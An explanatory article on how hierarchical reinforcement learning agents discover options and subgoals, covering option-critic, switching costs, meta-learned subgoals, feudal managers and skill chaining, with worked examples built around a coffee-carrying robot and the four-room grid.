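# How agents discover their own options and goals: reward relevance, composability, diversity, empowerment, coverage and tests of plausibility

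## Options, goals and the problem of finding them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In the basic setting, the agent chooses one small action at every time step. Useful tasks can take thousands of steps, and people cope with long tasks by breaking them into pieces, such as finding the keys, driving to the shop and paying. Hierarchical reinforcement learning equips agents with such pieces, often called options. Engineers have often written options by hand. Option discovery is the harder problem of getting an agent to construct them from its own experience, and much of the difficulty lies in deciding which outcomes the agent should learn to bring about. Five rules of thumb for scoring candidate outcomes recur in the literature, but under all five an outcome can score well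 even if the agent has no means of achieving it.

### A robot and a cup of coffee

Suppose a household robot must carry a cup of coffee from the kitchen to a desk in the study. The state is everything that affects what happens next, including where the robot is, whether the gripper holds the cup, and whether the study door is open. At each time step the robot takes an action, such as rolling forward ten centimetres or closing the gripper. The environment then moves to a new state, with some randomness because wheels slip, and returns a number called the reward. Here the reward is 1 when the cup arrives on the desk and 0 at every other step. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state, and learning means improving the policy.

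Improving it in what sense? Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, give the usual objective. The agent should maximise its expected return, which is the sum

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ (the discount factor) is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1 that shrinks rewards the later they come. With γ = 0.9, a cup that arrives on the tenth step is worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. On the hundredth step it is worth about 0.00003. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onward if the agent keeps to the policy. Standing beside the desk with the cup in the gripper has a high value, and sitting on the charger in the hall has a low one. Many learning algorithms estimate these values from experience and shift the policy towards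 actions that lead to better states.

Getting started is hard. If the robot has four possible moves at each step, and only one sequence of twenty moves delivers the cup, then moving at random succeeds about once in a trillion attempts (4²⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹²). Until the first success every reward is zero, so the robot has nothing to learn from. If it instead chooses among four larger pieces of behaviour, and a particular sequence of three delivers the cup, random choice succeeds about once in 64 attempts. Real tasks are more forgiving because many routes lead to a desk, but the arithmetic shows why larger pieces are attractive.

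### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave such pieces their standard mathematical form and called them options. An option has three parts, which their example of opening a door makes concrete:

- an initiation set I, the states in which the agent may start the option (those in which there is a door);
- a policy π, which picks the actions while the option runs (reach for the knob, grasp it, turn it);
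- a termination condition β, which gives for each state the probability that the option stops there (1 once the door is open).

When an option stops, the agent chooses the next one using a rule called the high-level policy. A single action counts as an option that always lasts one step, so the high-level policy can mix single actions and longer options. Designers commonly add a time limit so that an option that isn't making progress eventually stops.

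The paper's best-known illustration is a grid of four rooms joined by hallway cells. An agent on the grid can move up, down, left or right, and a move goes in the intended direction two times out of three. Sutton and colleagues gave the agent eight hallway options, two per room, each of which takes it from anywhere in the room to one of the room's exits. They then ran a planning procedure that repeatedly recalculates each cell's value from the values of the places it leads to. With single actions only, accurate values spread outward from the goal by one cell per pass, and most cells were still at zero after two passes. With the hallway options, values spread room by room, and two passes produced an optimal plan for the whole grid.

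That was a favourable case because the goal was a hallway. When Sutton and colleagues moved the goal to the middle of a room, planning with only the hallway options could never solve the task, since no option ended in the new location. When they added the single actions back, planning solved the task and found good values across the grid by the fourth pass.

Good options help an agent plan, explore and learn faster, but they do not improve the best performance it can achieve. Klissarov and colleagues point out that single actions are always enough to express an optimal policy, and that an agent confined to a fixed set of options may be unable to behave optimally. Bad options can also make learning slower than it would be with no options.

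The experimenters supplied the eight hallway options. In a further test, the agent learned the options' policies. Each option received a value of +1 for ending at its target hallway and 0 for ending anywhere else outside the room, and the learned values approached the correct ones while the agent moved purely at random. But the experimenters still had to specify the target hallways. The 1999 paper acknowledges that it does "not address the larger question of the source of the subgoals".

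### How a subgoal becomes an option

For the purposes of discovery, a goal is a condition the agent can try to bring about. *Scaling Goal-based Exploration via Pruning Proto-goals* (Bagaria and Schaul, 2023) uses attainment goals, in which the agent receives a reward of 0 at each step until the condition holds, then receives a reward of 1 and the attempt ends.

The value of an attainment goal is therefore the probability of success, discounted for the time success takes. If a policy opens the study door on the fifth step in 80% of attempts and never opens it in the rest, then with γ = 0.9 its value is 0.8 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.52.

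A goal need not describe a complete state. "The study door is open" is true in many states, whatever the robot is carrying and wherever the cup is. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), a survey of agents that set their own goals, therefore defines a goal as a compact description that the agent can use as an input, paired with a function that measures whether, or how nearly, the agent has achieved it.

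A subgoal is a goal that an option pursues on the way to something else. Turning a subgoal into an option is nearly mechanical, and Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026) describe how to do it in *Going Beyond State-Reaching*. A classifier defines the subgoal. For example, it might return 1 for states in which the study door is open and 0 for all others. The option terminates when the classifier returns 1, and the same output is the reward for training the option's policy with any standard algorithm. The value of a state approximates the discounted chance of success from there, so the agent can define the initiation set, the states where the option may start, as those whose value exceeds a threshold. As practice improves the policy, values rise and the initiation set widens.

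Once a person or an algorithm has picked a subgoal, ordinary reinforcement learning supplies the rest of the option. Another approach requires no subgoal to be stated in advance. The agent has a single policy that takes a code z as an extra input, and training assigns a different behaviour, or skill, to each value of z.

### One policy for many goals

A goal-conditioned policy, written π(a | s, g), takes the goal as an input alongside the state, so one network can learn to pursue hundreds of goals. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that some researchers call this a universal policy. Training a separate network for each goal would waste most of what the goals have in common. For example, a robot that can reach the kitchen doorway has already learned most of what it needs to reach the fridge beside it. Researchers hope that a shared policy will generalise, so that practice on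 some goals improves performance on others, including goals the agent has never tried.

Early in training, a goal-conditioned agent fails at nearly everything and earns almost no reward. Hindsight relabelling, introduced by Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, lets the agent learn from these failures. In their example, a hockey player misses the net to the right, but the shot would have been perfect had the net stood further right. The agent stores each attempt twice, once with the goal it was pursuing and once with a goal it reached, such as the final state, and recalculates the rewards to match. The relabelled data are valid because the goal affects what the agent does but not how the environment responds. The learning algorithm has to be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions chosen for some other purpose. In a toy test, the agent had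 to turn one random row of n bits into another by flipping one bit at a time. A standard deep Q-learning agent could handle rows of up to 13 bits, or 8,192 possible rows. With relabelling it could handle 50 bits, or more than 10¹⁵ possible rows. Relabelling makes goals easier to learn but does not determine which goals are worth learning.

### The discovery problem

Klissarov and colleagues define option discovery as constructing a set of options from data, with all three parts of each option specified. There are two easy ways to avoid the problem, and neither is satisfactory.

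The designer can write a short list of goals, such as "cup in gripper", "study door open" and "cup on desk" for the coffee robot. This works well, largely because the designer has already done the hard part of the task. But the list helps little when somebody asks the same robot to do the laundry.

At the other extreme, every state the agent has observed can count as a goal. This requires no human judgement, but Bagaria and Schaul argue that it loses most of the benefit of abstraction. A flat with twenty movable objects, each in one of two places, has more than a million arrangements. If each arrangement is a goal, the agent has more than a million goals to learn, whereas the single condition "the cup is on the desk" covers half of the arrangements. The agent's time and network capacity are limited, and it would use nearly all of both on distinctions that make no difference.

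An agent needs to find its own set of goals and keep that set small enough to learn. In 2026 Bagaria and colleagues still described discovery as the core bottleneck in scaling hierarchical reinforcement learning to long tasks with rich observations. Klissarov and colleagues warn that finding the structure of a problem may take more data and computation than solving the problem directly without options, so discovery makes most sense when the agent will reuse its options across many tasks.

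Most discovery methods fit a loop of four operations, which the same survey sets out and illustrates with a robot that learns to grasp:

1. Collect data. The agent acts in the environment with whatever options and high-level policy it has so far, and stores what happens.
2. Specify objectives. It uses the data to decide what its options should achieve. Here it would pick out grasping as a useful subgoal and define a reward for holding the object.
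3. Learn the options. It trains a policy to earn that reward, and works out where the option may start (near the object) and when it stops (with the object held).
4. Learn when to use them. It updates the high-level policy, so that the robot grasps things when grasping helps with the task.

Then the loop repeats, and the new options change what data the agent can collect. Some methods run all four operations continually. Others discover options in a separate phase before the agent sees any task, and a few never revise an option once they have made it. A method's main idea usually lies in the second operation. For instance, one old family of methods searches the recorded transitions for bottlenecks, such as a doorway that every route between two rooms must pass through, makes each bottleneck a subgoal, and then follows the general procedure.

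### Five ways to score a goal

Bagaria and Schaul list five heuristics that researchers have used to choose options and goals. Reward relevance is how much a goal or option helps the agent earn the task's reward. Composability is how well options chain together, with one ending where another can begin. Diversity is high when an agent's behaviours have visibly different results. Empowerment is how much control the agent has over what happens next. Coverage is how much pursuing a goal takes the agent to states it has rarely or never visited.

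Diversity and empowerment both rest on a quantity from information theory, mutual information, which in turn rests on entropy. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a variable Z takes the value z with probability p(z), its entropy is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among eight equally likely possibilities has 3 bits, and a foregone conclusion has 0. The mutual information between Z and another variable S is the drop in uncertainty about Z, on average, when S becomes known:

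I(Z; S) = H(Z) − H(Z | S).

Suppose the robot has two skills and flips a fair coin to pick one, so H(Z) is 1 bit. An observer sees only the room S where the robot ends up. If one skill always ends in the kitchen and the other always in the study, the observer can identify the skill with no remaining uncertainty, and the mutual information is the full 1 bit. If both skills end in each room half the time, the observer learns nothing about the skill from the room, and the mutual information is 0. If each skill ends in its own room 90% of the time and in the other room otherwise, the observer's best guess is right 90% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.47 bits, and the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

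Because mutual information is symmetric, the same quantity can serve two heuristics. It measures diversity as how well an observer can infer the skill from the outcome, and control as how much the agent's choice determines the outcome.

### Desirable and impossible

All five heuristics measure desirability, or how much pursuing a goal would be worth. They do not measure plausibility, or whether the agent could achieve the goal at all. Bagaria and Schaul argue that in a large space of candidate goals, a measure of desirability needs to be paired with a test of plausibility. One of their examples of an unreachable goal is being in London and Paris at the same time. A coverage score that favours whatever the agent has achieved least often would rank this goal at the top, because the agent has never achieved it. Failed attempts do not add to the count of successes, so the goal would stay there,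 and an agent guided only by that score would keep practising it.

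## Reward relevance: options that raise the task's reward

The most direct way to judge an option is by the reward it helps the agent earn. The agent can then learn options without a list of candidate subgoals, by gradually adjusting each option to raise expected return, as it would an ordinary policy. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced the best-known method of this kind, option-critic. Its options tend to degenerate during training, and much of the later research is about preventing this.

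### How option-critic learns

The designer chooses only the number of options. The policy π_o(a | s) and termination function β_o(s) of each option o start out uninformative and are trained alongside the high-level policy. Bacon and colleagues let every option start in every state instead of learning initiation sets.

The agent also estimates two values. Q(s, o) is the expected return when the agent is in state s and running option o. V(s) is the expected return when it is in s and about to choose an option, so it is the average of Q(s, o) over the options, weighted by how often the high-level policy picks each one. The difference is the advantage of staying with the current option:

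A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s).

Suppose the agent is running option o in state s, takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It then does four things:

1. It re-estimates the value of taking a as r + γ[(1 − β_o(s′)) Q(s′, o) + β_o(s′) max Q(s′, ·)]. The bracket averages two cases: the option carries on, or it stops and the best available option takes over.
2. It updates the option's policy. Action a becomes more likely in s if its estimated value is above the option's average there, and less likely if it is below.
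3. It updates the termination function. If ϑ stands for that function's parameters and α for the learning rate, the update is ϑ ← ϑ − α · ∂β_o(s′)/∂ϑ · A(s′, o). Because of the minus sign, a positive advantage lowers the chance of stopping in s′ and a negative advantage raises it.
4. It stops the option with probability β_o(s′), and if the option stops, the high-level policy picks the next one.

The values in step 2 include rewards that arrive long after the option has stopped. Unlike an option trained only to reach its own subgoal, an option trained on these values therefore gets credit for ending in a state from which the agent can earn more reward later.

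### Moving the goal in Four Rooms

Bacon and colleagues tested option-critic on the four-room grid for which Sutton and colleagues had picked hallway options by hand. The agent started each episode in a random cell and received a reward of 1 at the goal, initially in the east doorway, and 0 elsewhere. One move in three failed and sent the agent to a random neighbouring cell. After 1,000 episodes, the experimenters moved the goal to a random place in the lower right room and measured how quickly each agent recovered. They compared option-critic, with four and with eight options, against two learners that used only single actions, and averaged the results over 350 runs.

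Before the move, option-critic learned about as fast as the other two learners, although it was building its options from scratch at the same time. After the move, it recovered faster than either of them. Its options stopped most often near the doorways, though no one had told the agent that doorways matter. In a separate test, option-critic with eight options beat the original deep Q-network, a well-known game-playing agent without options, on three of four Atari games.

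### Why options shrink to single steps

A greedy high-level policy always picks the option with the highest estimated value, so V(s) equals the highest Q(s, o). The best option then has an advantage of 0 and every worse option has a negative advantage, so training can raise the chance that an option stops but never lower it.

In a state where the current option is worth Q = 5.00 and the best one is worth V = 5.02, A = −0.02. If the option's probability of stopping there is 50%, and that probability is the usual S-shaped function of a single parameter, one update with a learning rate of 0.25 raises it to about 50.03%. The change is tiny, but no later update reverses it. Because value estimates are noisy, an option that is really the best will also sometimes look slightly worse than another, and each time it does, its chance of stopping goes up.

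Bacon and colleagues expected this, because single actions are enough for optimal behaviour and maximising return therefore gives no reason to keep options long. To counter it, they added 0.01 to the advantage in the termination update. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) justified this margin in *When Waiting is not an Option*. Choosing an option takes computation, so the agent should incur a small penalty η, called the deliberation cost or switching cost, whenever it switches. The termination update then uses A + η in place of A. With η = 0.05, the sum in the example is −0.02 + 0.05 = +0.03, so the option becomes less likely to stop. Another option now has to be better by more than 0.05 before training favours a switch.

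Longer options spread the penalty η over more steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, an option that always stops after one step incurs η at every step, while one that continues with probability 0.9 incurs about 0.11η per step.

Harb and colleagues tried this on Atari games. Without the cost, the probability of ending an option rose quickly to 100%, so every option lasted a single step. With the cost, the agent playing Amidar, a game on a grid of paths, kept to one option along a stretch of path and ended it at intersections, where a player has a decision to make.

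Somebody has to choose η, however, and a good value in one game may be a poor one in another. The cost is in units of reward, so 0.05 is a heavy charge where states are worth 0.1 and a negligible one where they are worth hundreds. These are the final scores in the simplest version of the method:

| Switching cost | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
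| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

Some switching cost was clearly better than none, and 0.02 was the best of these settings in all four games. The pattern was much less consistent in a variant that also counted future switching costs, where the agent scored 700 on Asterix at a cost of 0.010 and 8,700 at 0.025, and 0 on Hero at 0.005. Agents with options also did not consistently outperform the same underlying learner without them, which had published scores of 6,723 on Asterix and 28,766 on Hero. Those scores came from different starting positions and may not be directly comparable.

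### What the extra options contribute

In Four Rooms, option-critic does better with more options even when each option lasts only one step. *When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) forced every option to stop after each step in a version of the task with a penalty of 1 per step. The expected number of steps to the goal still fell from 963 with one option to 122 with eight. The improvement was almost the same with learned termination, from 963 to 117, although researchers have usually taken the benefit of more options as evidence that longer behaviours help.

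Liu and Jing argue that the options were compensating for a fault in the learner. The original settings multiply each advantage by 250 before it affects the choice of action. If four actions start out equally likely, an advantage of 0.032 for one of them is enough to make the agent choose it more than 99.9% of the time. The agent then almost never tries the other three in that state, so it cannot discover that they are better. Liu and Jing call this policy necrosis. In one set of runs, a typical option had locked onto a wrong action in about 59% of states, however many options there were. But different options failed in different states, and with eight options, all of them failed in only 4% of states.

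If that is right, fixing the fault should make the extra options unnecessary. Liu and Jing took half-trained agents, continued their training with 10% random actions inside the options, and then tested them with that randomness switched off. In the original task, with its single reward at the goal, agents with one option needed 55 steps on average, compared with 307 for the same agents trained without the random actions. All 350 runs improved. Agents with eight options needed 56 steps without the random actions.

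I find this hard to reconcile with the usual account of option-critic's success, at least in Four Rooms. Liu and Jing did not rerun the test in which the goal moves, but the learners without options had the same extreme setting for randomness in action choice in that test too. Part of option-critic's faster recovery may therefore have come from having spare policies.

### One option that does everything

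Options can also collapse in the opposite direction, until the agent uses a single option that never stops and is in effect an ordinary reinforcement learner. Kamat and Precup (2020), in *Diversity Enriched Option-Critic*, describe runs in which one option learns to solve the whole task while the others fall out of use. They blame the termination update, which ends an option as soon as another looks better, so the weaker option gets little practice and falls further behind. In their two-option tests on simulated walking robots, option-critic ended up relying on one option.

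One remedy is to train the termination function so that options are more likely to stop in states where their choices of action differ most, regardless of how much their values differ. After the goal moved on the four-room grid, an agent trained this way recovered almost 70 steps faster than option-critic. On the walking robots, both options stayed in use.

A switching cost makes this second collapse more likely. Wan and Sutton (2022), in *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning*, point out that if there is only one task, the agent makes the fewest decisions by choosing a single option that completes it from start to finish. That option is unlikely to help much with other tasks. If there are more tasks than options, the agent cannot dedicate an option to each task, and it does better with options for the parts that the solutions share.

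### Learning options from many tasks

Wan and Sutton built their method on this argument. They wanted to speed up planning, in which an agent computes good behaviour from a model of its environment. Planning takes longer when a solution chains together many options or when the agent has many options to consider at each decision. They therefore maximised the return across a set of tasks, minus a penalty at each decision proportional to the number of options available.

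The agent trained on a four-room grid with 20 goal locations and was tested on 16 others. It had four single-step actions and two options to learn, and was penalised 1 for each step and 1.2 for each decision. One learned option moved clockwise through the rooms and the other anticlockwise, both stopping at room entrances. In the best runs, planning with these options took as few operations as planning with two hand-designed hallway options. In a further experiment with eight options, the agent also learned where each option was worth considering, which greatly reduced planning. Each training run took 100 million steps on a small grid, so the savings in planning would have to accumulate over a great many later tasks to outweigh the computation used in training.

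Veeriah, Zahavy and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of Options via Meta-Learned Subgoals*, used many tasks in another way. In their method, MODAC, each option has its own reward function, and the agent learns these functions by how useful the resulting options turn out to be. Learning runs in two nested loops:

- In the inner loop, each option's policy learns to maximise that option's own reward. A manager, which chooses among the options and the single actions, learns to maximise the task's reward minus a switching cost.
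- In the outer loop, the agent tries the updated policies on newly drawn tasks. It calculates how a small change in the option rewards would have changed what the options learned, and so the return, and adjusts the option rewards and stopping rules accordingly.

Researchers call this calculation a meta-gradient because it takes a gradient through a learning step that also follows a gradient. If a slightly larger reward for reaching the study door gave the coffee robot an option that helped it deliver coffee, fetch books and close windows, the outer loop would increase that reward further. Only the manager receives a description of the current task, so the options have to be useful across tasks.

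Veeriah and colleagues tested MODAC on a four-room grid with training goals in three of the rooms. Of the four options it learned, three each led to one of those rooms, and the fourth was redundant. The options lasted 5.46 steps on average. The researchers then froze the options and gave them to an untrained manager with unseen goals. This manager learned substantially faster than an agent with only single actions, and faster than managers using options from option-critic or from MLSH, another method that learns shared options from many tasks. The managers in those two comparisons could also choose single actions, so MODAC had no advantage in that respect.

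MODAC was given the same test in DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional mazes that the agent sees in first person. The agent learned five options in small mazes, and a new manager then learned to choose among them in large mazes, on four families of tasks. MODAC's options led to better results than the options from option-critic and MLSH in all four families. Compared with an agent without options, the manager learned faster in all four and reached a higher final score in three. MODAC's options lasted about 12 steps and controlled the agent more than 95% of the time.

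The main comparison does not count the 200 million frames of experience used to find the options. In one family, the researchers counted the training experience and limited it to 5 or 10 million frames, and MODAC still learned faster than the agent without options. MODAC still required tuning the switching cost, which worked best at 0.05 on the grid. It also depends on a designer to supply a good range of tasks. For example, no training goal lay in the fourth room, and no option specialised in going there.

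### Managers that set goals for workers

MODAC's manager descends from feudal reinforcement learning, which Dayan and Hinton proposed in 1993. The manager sets a goal for a worker and learns from the task's reward. The worker is rewarded only for achieving that goal, even if the goal was a bad choice for the task. If the coffee robot's manager sends the worker to the study without the cup, the worker is still rewarded for arriving, and the manager learns from the missing delivery. Later systems replaced a fixed list of goals with a continuous range. In the FeUdal Networks of Vezhnevets and colleagues (2017), a goal is a direction in a space of learned features. Nachum and colleagues (2018) used a desired change in the agent's state as the goal.

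The worker can learn from every goal it reaches, including those that earn nothing in the task, but the manager needs the task's reward to learn which goals are worth setting. The manager must also adapt as the worker changes, since a goal the worker once failed to reach may become reachable with practice. According to Liu and Jing's summary, Nachum and colleagues found in 2019 that most of the gain from such hierarchies came from better exploration at the manager's level.

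### The cost of committing to an option

An agent that commits to an option can't switch until that option ends, even if another becomes better. This may happen to the coffee robot if someone shuts the study door while it is heading there. In October 2026, Liu and Jing distinguished two resulting losses in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. One comes from running every option to its end after training, and the other from training the high-level policy on the assumption that it will do so. "Semi-Markov" refers to decisions made at irregular intervals, as they are when each option runs to its end.

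They constructed a small grid on which they could calculate both exactly. Each step costs 1, so a return closer to zero is better:

| High-level policy trained for | Options run to their end | Agent chooses again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| options that run to their end | −12 | −11 |
| choosing again at every step | −14 | −8 |

Letting the conventionally trained agent reconsider saves one step on average, and training it to reconsider saves three more. Liu and Jing proved that in a two-level hierarchy, if the high-level policy is optimal for options that run to completion, letting it choose again at every step never lowers the return. Choosing again can lower the return in hierarchies with more levels, because the lower levels may pursue their own rewards.

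Letting an agent reconsider an option before it ends can improve performance, but the benefit varies by task. In Four Rooms with eight options and moves that slipped a third of the time, option-critic took 28.9 steps to reach the goal when its options ran to their end. The same policies took 23.4 steps when the agent chose again at every step, and policies trained to act this way took 16.8. In a goal-setting hierarchy, letting the manager reconsider raised a simulated four-legged robot's success rate from 49% to 72% on one task, but the gains on three other tasks were only 2 to 3 percentage points. On a simulated running robot, the improvements were small compared with the variation between runs.

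Committing to an option still helped during training. Agents that reconsidered at every step from the beginning learned less well, and the most successful Four Rooms agents gathered their experience by running options to their end. This seems to conflict with Liu and Jing's September paper, in which forcing options to stop at every step did little harm and, with eight options, often helped. A likely reason is that the forced stops in September also applied to the values from which the options learned, while in the October experiments the options learned as if they would continue, even when the agent interrupted them.

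### When reward is rare

All of these methods need some reward to learn from. Until the coffee robot's first delivery, Q and V are zero for every state and option, so every advantage is zero, and so are option-critic's updates to the options' policies and termination functions. MODAC's outer loop has no differences in return to learn from, and a feudal manager can't learn which goals are better. The problem is barely noticeable in Four Rooms, because an agent moving at random through about a hundred cells soon reaches the goal.

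In their survey, Klissarov and colleagues similarly conclude that learning options from the task's reward mainly helps an agent work out which earlier decisions earned a reward and, to a lesser degree, helps with transfer to new tasks. They do not list exploration among the benefits. Kamat and Precup found that option-critic settled on poor solutions in two three-dimensional navigation tasks with sparse rewards.

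A switching cost can further delay the first reward. While every advantage is zero, only the margin η remains in the termination update, and it lowers the chance of ending the current option in every state the agent visits. So before it finds any reward, the agent learns to stay with whichever option it happened to choose.

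## Composability: options that can be run one after another

An agent that has reached its goal a few times can learn which actions earned the reward and which states are good places to start from. It can then practise getting to those states. Composability favours options that end where the next option can succeed. Suppose the coffee robot has one option for driving up to the study door and another for pulling the door open. If the first option stops with the robot so close that the door hits it, the second will fail, even if each works well when tested alone.

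An option's effect set is the set of states in which it actually stops. A second option can reliably follow the first if its initiation set contains the first option's whole effect set. Partial overlap is not enough. The 2024 paper *Composing Option Sequences by Adaptation* describes a pick-and-place task in which options with overlapping start and end regions still failed when run one after another.

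### Building a chain backwards from the goal

Konidaris and Barto (2009), in *Skill Discovery in Continuous Reinforcement Learning Domains using Skill Chaining*, proposed an algorithm that constructs options to fit together:

1. When the agent first reaches the goal, it creates an option with the goal as its subgoal. It trains the option's policy on the task's reward plus a bonus for reaching the subgoal.
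2. It runs the option from different states and records whether each attempt succeeds. A classifier trained on these records predicts where the option will work, and the states it accepts form the initiation set.
3. The agent makes that region the subgoal of a new option, and trains the new option in the same way.
4. It keeps adding options until one of the initiation sets contains the state where the task starts.

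The first option the coffee robot learns might cover the last metre to the desk, with the cup already in the gripper. The next would bring the robot and cup to that area from elsewhere in the study, and another would bring them in from the hall. The first option fails whenever the gripper is empty, so its initiation set should exclude those states. An option that runs earlier must therefore pick up the cup, although nobody listed that as a subgoal.

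The agent's high-level policy can skip an option in the chain or use single actions where they work better. If the task has several starting places, more than one option can lead to the same region, and the chain becomes a tree.

Konidaris and Barto tested skill chaining on Pinball, in which the agent steers a ball around obstacles and into a hole. The state is the ball's position and velocity, so the agent may never see exactly the same state twice. The agent lost 5 points for each change of speed and 1 point for every other step, and earned 10,000 for reaching the hole. Over 100 runs, agents that built chains were well ahead of agents without options by the 50th episode, and they found good solutions consistently by the 250th. Agents given a finished set of options from earlier runs scored far more in their first episode than the agents without options eventually averaged.

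Part of the improvement came from dividing up the value function. A single function for the whole Pinball table is complicated, while each option needs only a simple one for its own region. Konidaris and Barto therefore expected no benefit in tasks where one simple function is enough.

### Deep skill chaining

The 2009 method worked with a few state variables and a short list of actions. *Option Discovery Using Deep Skill Chaining* (Bagaria and Konidaris, 2020) extended it to robots with continuous motor commands by giving each option its own neural networks.

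The agent begins with single actions only. Once it has reached the goal a set number of times, between one and ten depending on the task, it fits a boundary around the states in the last stretch of every successful attempt, as a first guess at the initiation set. It then runs the option and refines the boundary, counting successful starts as positive examples and timeouts as negative ones. After a fixed number of episodes, it freezes the boundary and starts on the next option.

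They tested the method on five simulated tasks:

| Task | What the agent has to do | Steps allowed per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Point-Maze | Steer a simple body around a U-shaped maze | 1,000 |
| Lock and Key | Fetch a key from one of four rooms and take it to a lock in another | 5,000 |
| E-Maze | Reach the same goal from either of two starting places | 1,500 |
| Reacher | Move a jointed arm to a fixed target | 500 |
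| Ant-Maze | Walk a four-legged robot around the U-shaped maze | 2,000 |

The experiments compared deep skill chaining with DDPG, a standard learner without options; a version of option-critic for continuous actions; and Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), a manager-and-worker system that uses hindsight relabelling. Results came from 20 runs per task, or five for Ant-Maze. Deep skill chaining outperformed DDPG and option-critic overall, though option-critic was ahead early in training on Reacher and E-Maze. Deep skill chaining did not use hindsight relabelling, but it still beat HAC on four tasks and roughly matched it on Lock and Key.

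In Lock and Key, the agent received no reward for picking up the key, but it still built a chain of options for going to the key, picking it up and carrying it to the lock. The experimenters had helped by choosing which state variables the initiation classifiers could use, namely the agent's position and whether it had the key.

### Why every link has to be reliable

Small failure rates add up over a chain. If each option hands over successfully with probability p, independently of the others, then a chain of n options succeeds with probability pⁿ:

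| Success rate of each link | 5 links | 20 links |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 59% | 12% |
| 0.98 | 90% | 67% |

An agent does better if it can try again after a failure. If each failure leaves it in a state where it can try once more, with the same 90% chance of success, each link succeeds 99% of the time and a chain of five links succeeds about 95% of the time.

Bagaria, Senthil and colleagues (2021) tracked this product in *Robustly Learning Composable Options in Deep Reinforcement Learning* while a simulated four-legged robot learned a maze. The product fell at first because each new option multiplied it by another number below 1, and the newest options were still poor. It rose once the chain was complete and the policies improved.

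Training can also break a chain that used to work. Suppose the robot's option for crossing the study fails a few times near the doorway, and its initiation set shrinks away from there. The option that brings the robot in from the hall now stops too early, before the robot reaches a place where the next option can start. It needs more training to reach its new subgoal, and its own initiation set may shrink in the meantime. The problem can spread back to the first option in the chain.

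Freezing each initiation set, as deep skill chaining does, prevents the subgoals from moving. But it also makes early mistakes permanent.

### Learning where an option works

The classifier in skill chaining would be adequate if each option's policy stayed fixed. Bagaria, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2023), in *Effectively Learning Initiation Sets in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, identify three problems that arise when the policy is still improving:

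- Old records become wrong. A state from which the option failed last week keeps its negative label even if the option would succeed there today.
- Mistaken exclusions tend to last. Once a state is outside the initiation set, the agent stops starting the option there, so it gets little practice and no chance to correct the label.
- A failed attempt may contain good decisions. The robot might drive perfectly from the kitchen to the hall and then get stuck. The classifier marks the kitchen as a bad starting place, even if other attempts have shown that the option usually succeeds from the hall.

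Their solution is to learn a separate value function, V(s), for the probability that the option's current policy will succeed from state s. After each step from s to s′, the agent updates it by

V(s) ← V(s) + α [target − V(s)]

where α is the learning rate. The target is 1 if s′ satisfies the subgoal, 0 if the attempt ends there in failure, and V(s′) if the attempt continues. This is a temporal-difference update, so called because it uses the difference between estimates at successive times.

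Suppose V is 0.2 in the kitchen and 0.8 in the hall, and α is 0.5. When the robot drives from the kitchen to the hall, V for the kitchen rises to 0.2 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.5, whatever happens later in that attempt. The agent can also keep learning from old data, because it recalculates the targets using the actions its current policy would choose.

This function, V, is undiscounted, so it is easier to interpret than the value function that trains the policy. With γ = 0.99, a state from which an option is certain to reach its subgoal on the hundredth step has a discounted value of only about 0.37. A threshold of 0.5 on the discounted value would exclude that state, but a threshold on V would include it because the probability of success is 1.

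Bagaria and colleagues also tried using V to correct the classifier. They weighted each success by V and each failure by 1 − V. If V has risen to 0.9 in a state where the option once failed, that failure now has a weight of 0.1.

They compared the methods on a four-room grid and on the first screen of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The ordinary classifier became less accurate during training because the options improved while its initiation sets stayed small. Both new methods produced more accurate initiation sets and options that worked from more places.

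In another test, a simulated robot arm had to learn where to grip an object while also learning to move it. Each of the three tasks had 250 possible starting positions. Most grips worked for opening a door, and even choosing them at random gave competitive results. Good grips were rarer for a lever and a sliding mechanism, where only the weighted classifier consistently led to success rates above 50%.

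An earlier version of deep skill chaining solved a medium-sized maze with the four-legged robot when its classifiers used only the robot's position, but failed when they used all 30 state variables. With either new way of learning initiation sets, deep skill chaining solved the maze reliably.

### Optimistic starts and pessimistic targets

Early in training, the agent has little evidence about where an option works. How it should treat a state it is unsure about depends on what it is about to do there.

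An agent deciding whether to start an option should be optimistic, because a mistake leads to only one failed attempt, which still provides data and practice. Bagaria, Abbatematteo and colleagues add a bonus B(s) to the estimated probability of success, V(s), and let the option start in a state when V(s) + B(s) exceeds a threshold. One version of the bonus is c/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has started the option in that state and c sets the size of the bonus. Another is the recent change in V, which directs practice to states where the option is getting better or worse.

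When the agent decides where an earlier option should end, it should be pessimistic about which states the next option can succeed from. If it wrongly includes a state, the earlier option learns to end where the next one fails, and every option further back then depends on that faulty transition.

Suppose an option's estimated chance of success from a given state is 0.6, the uncertainty is 0.25 and the threshold is 0.7. The optimistic estimate is 0.85, which is above the threshold, so the agent may start the option there. The pessimistic estimate is 0.35, which is below the threshold, so no other option should aim for that state.

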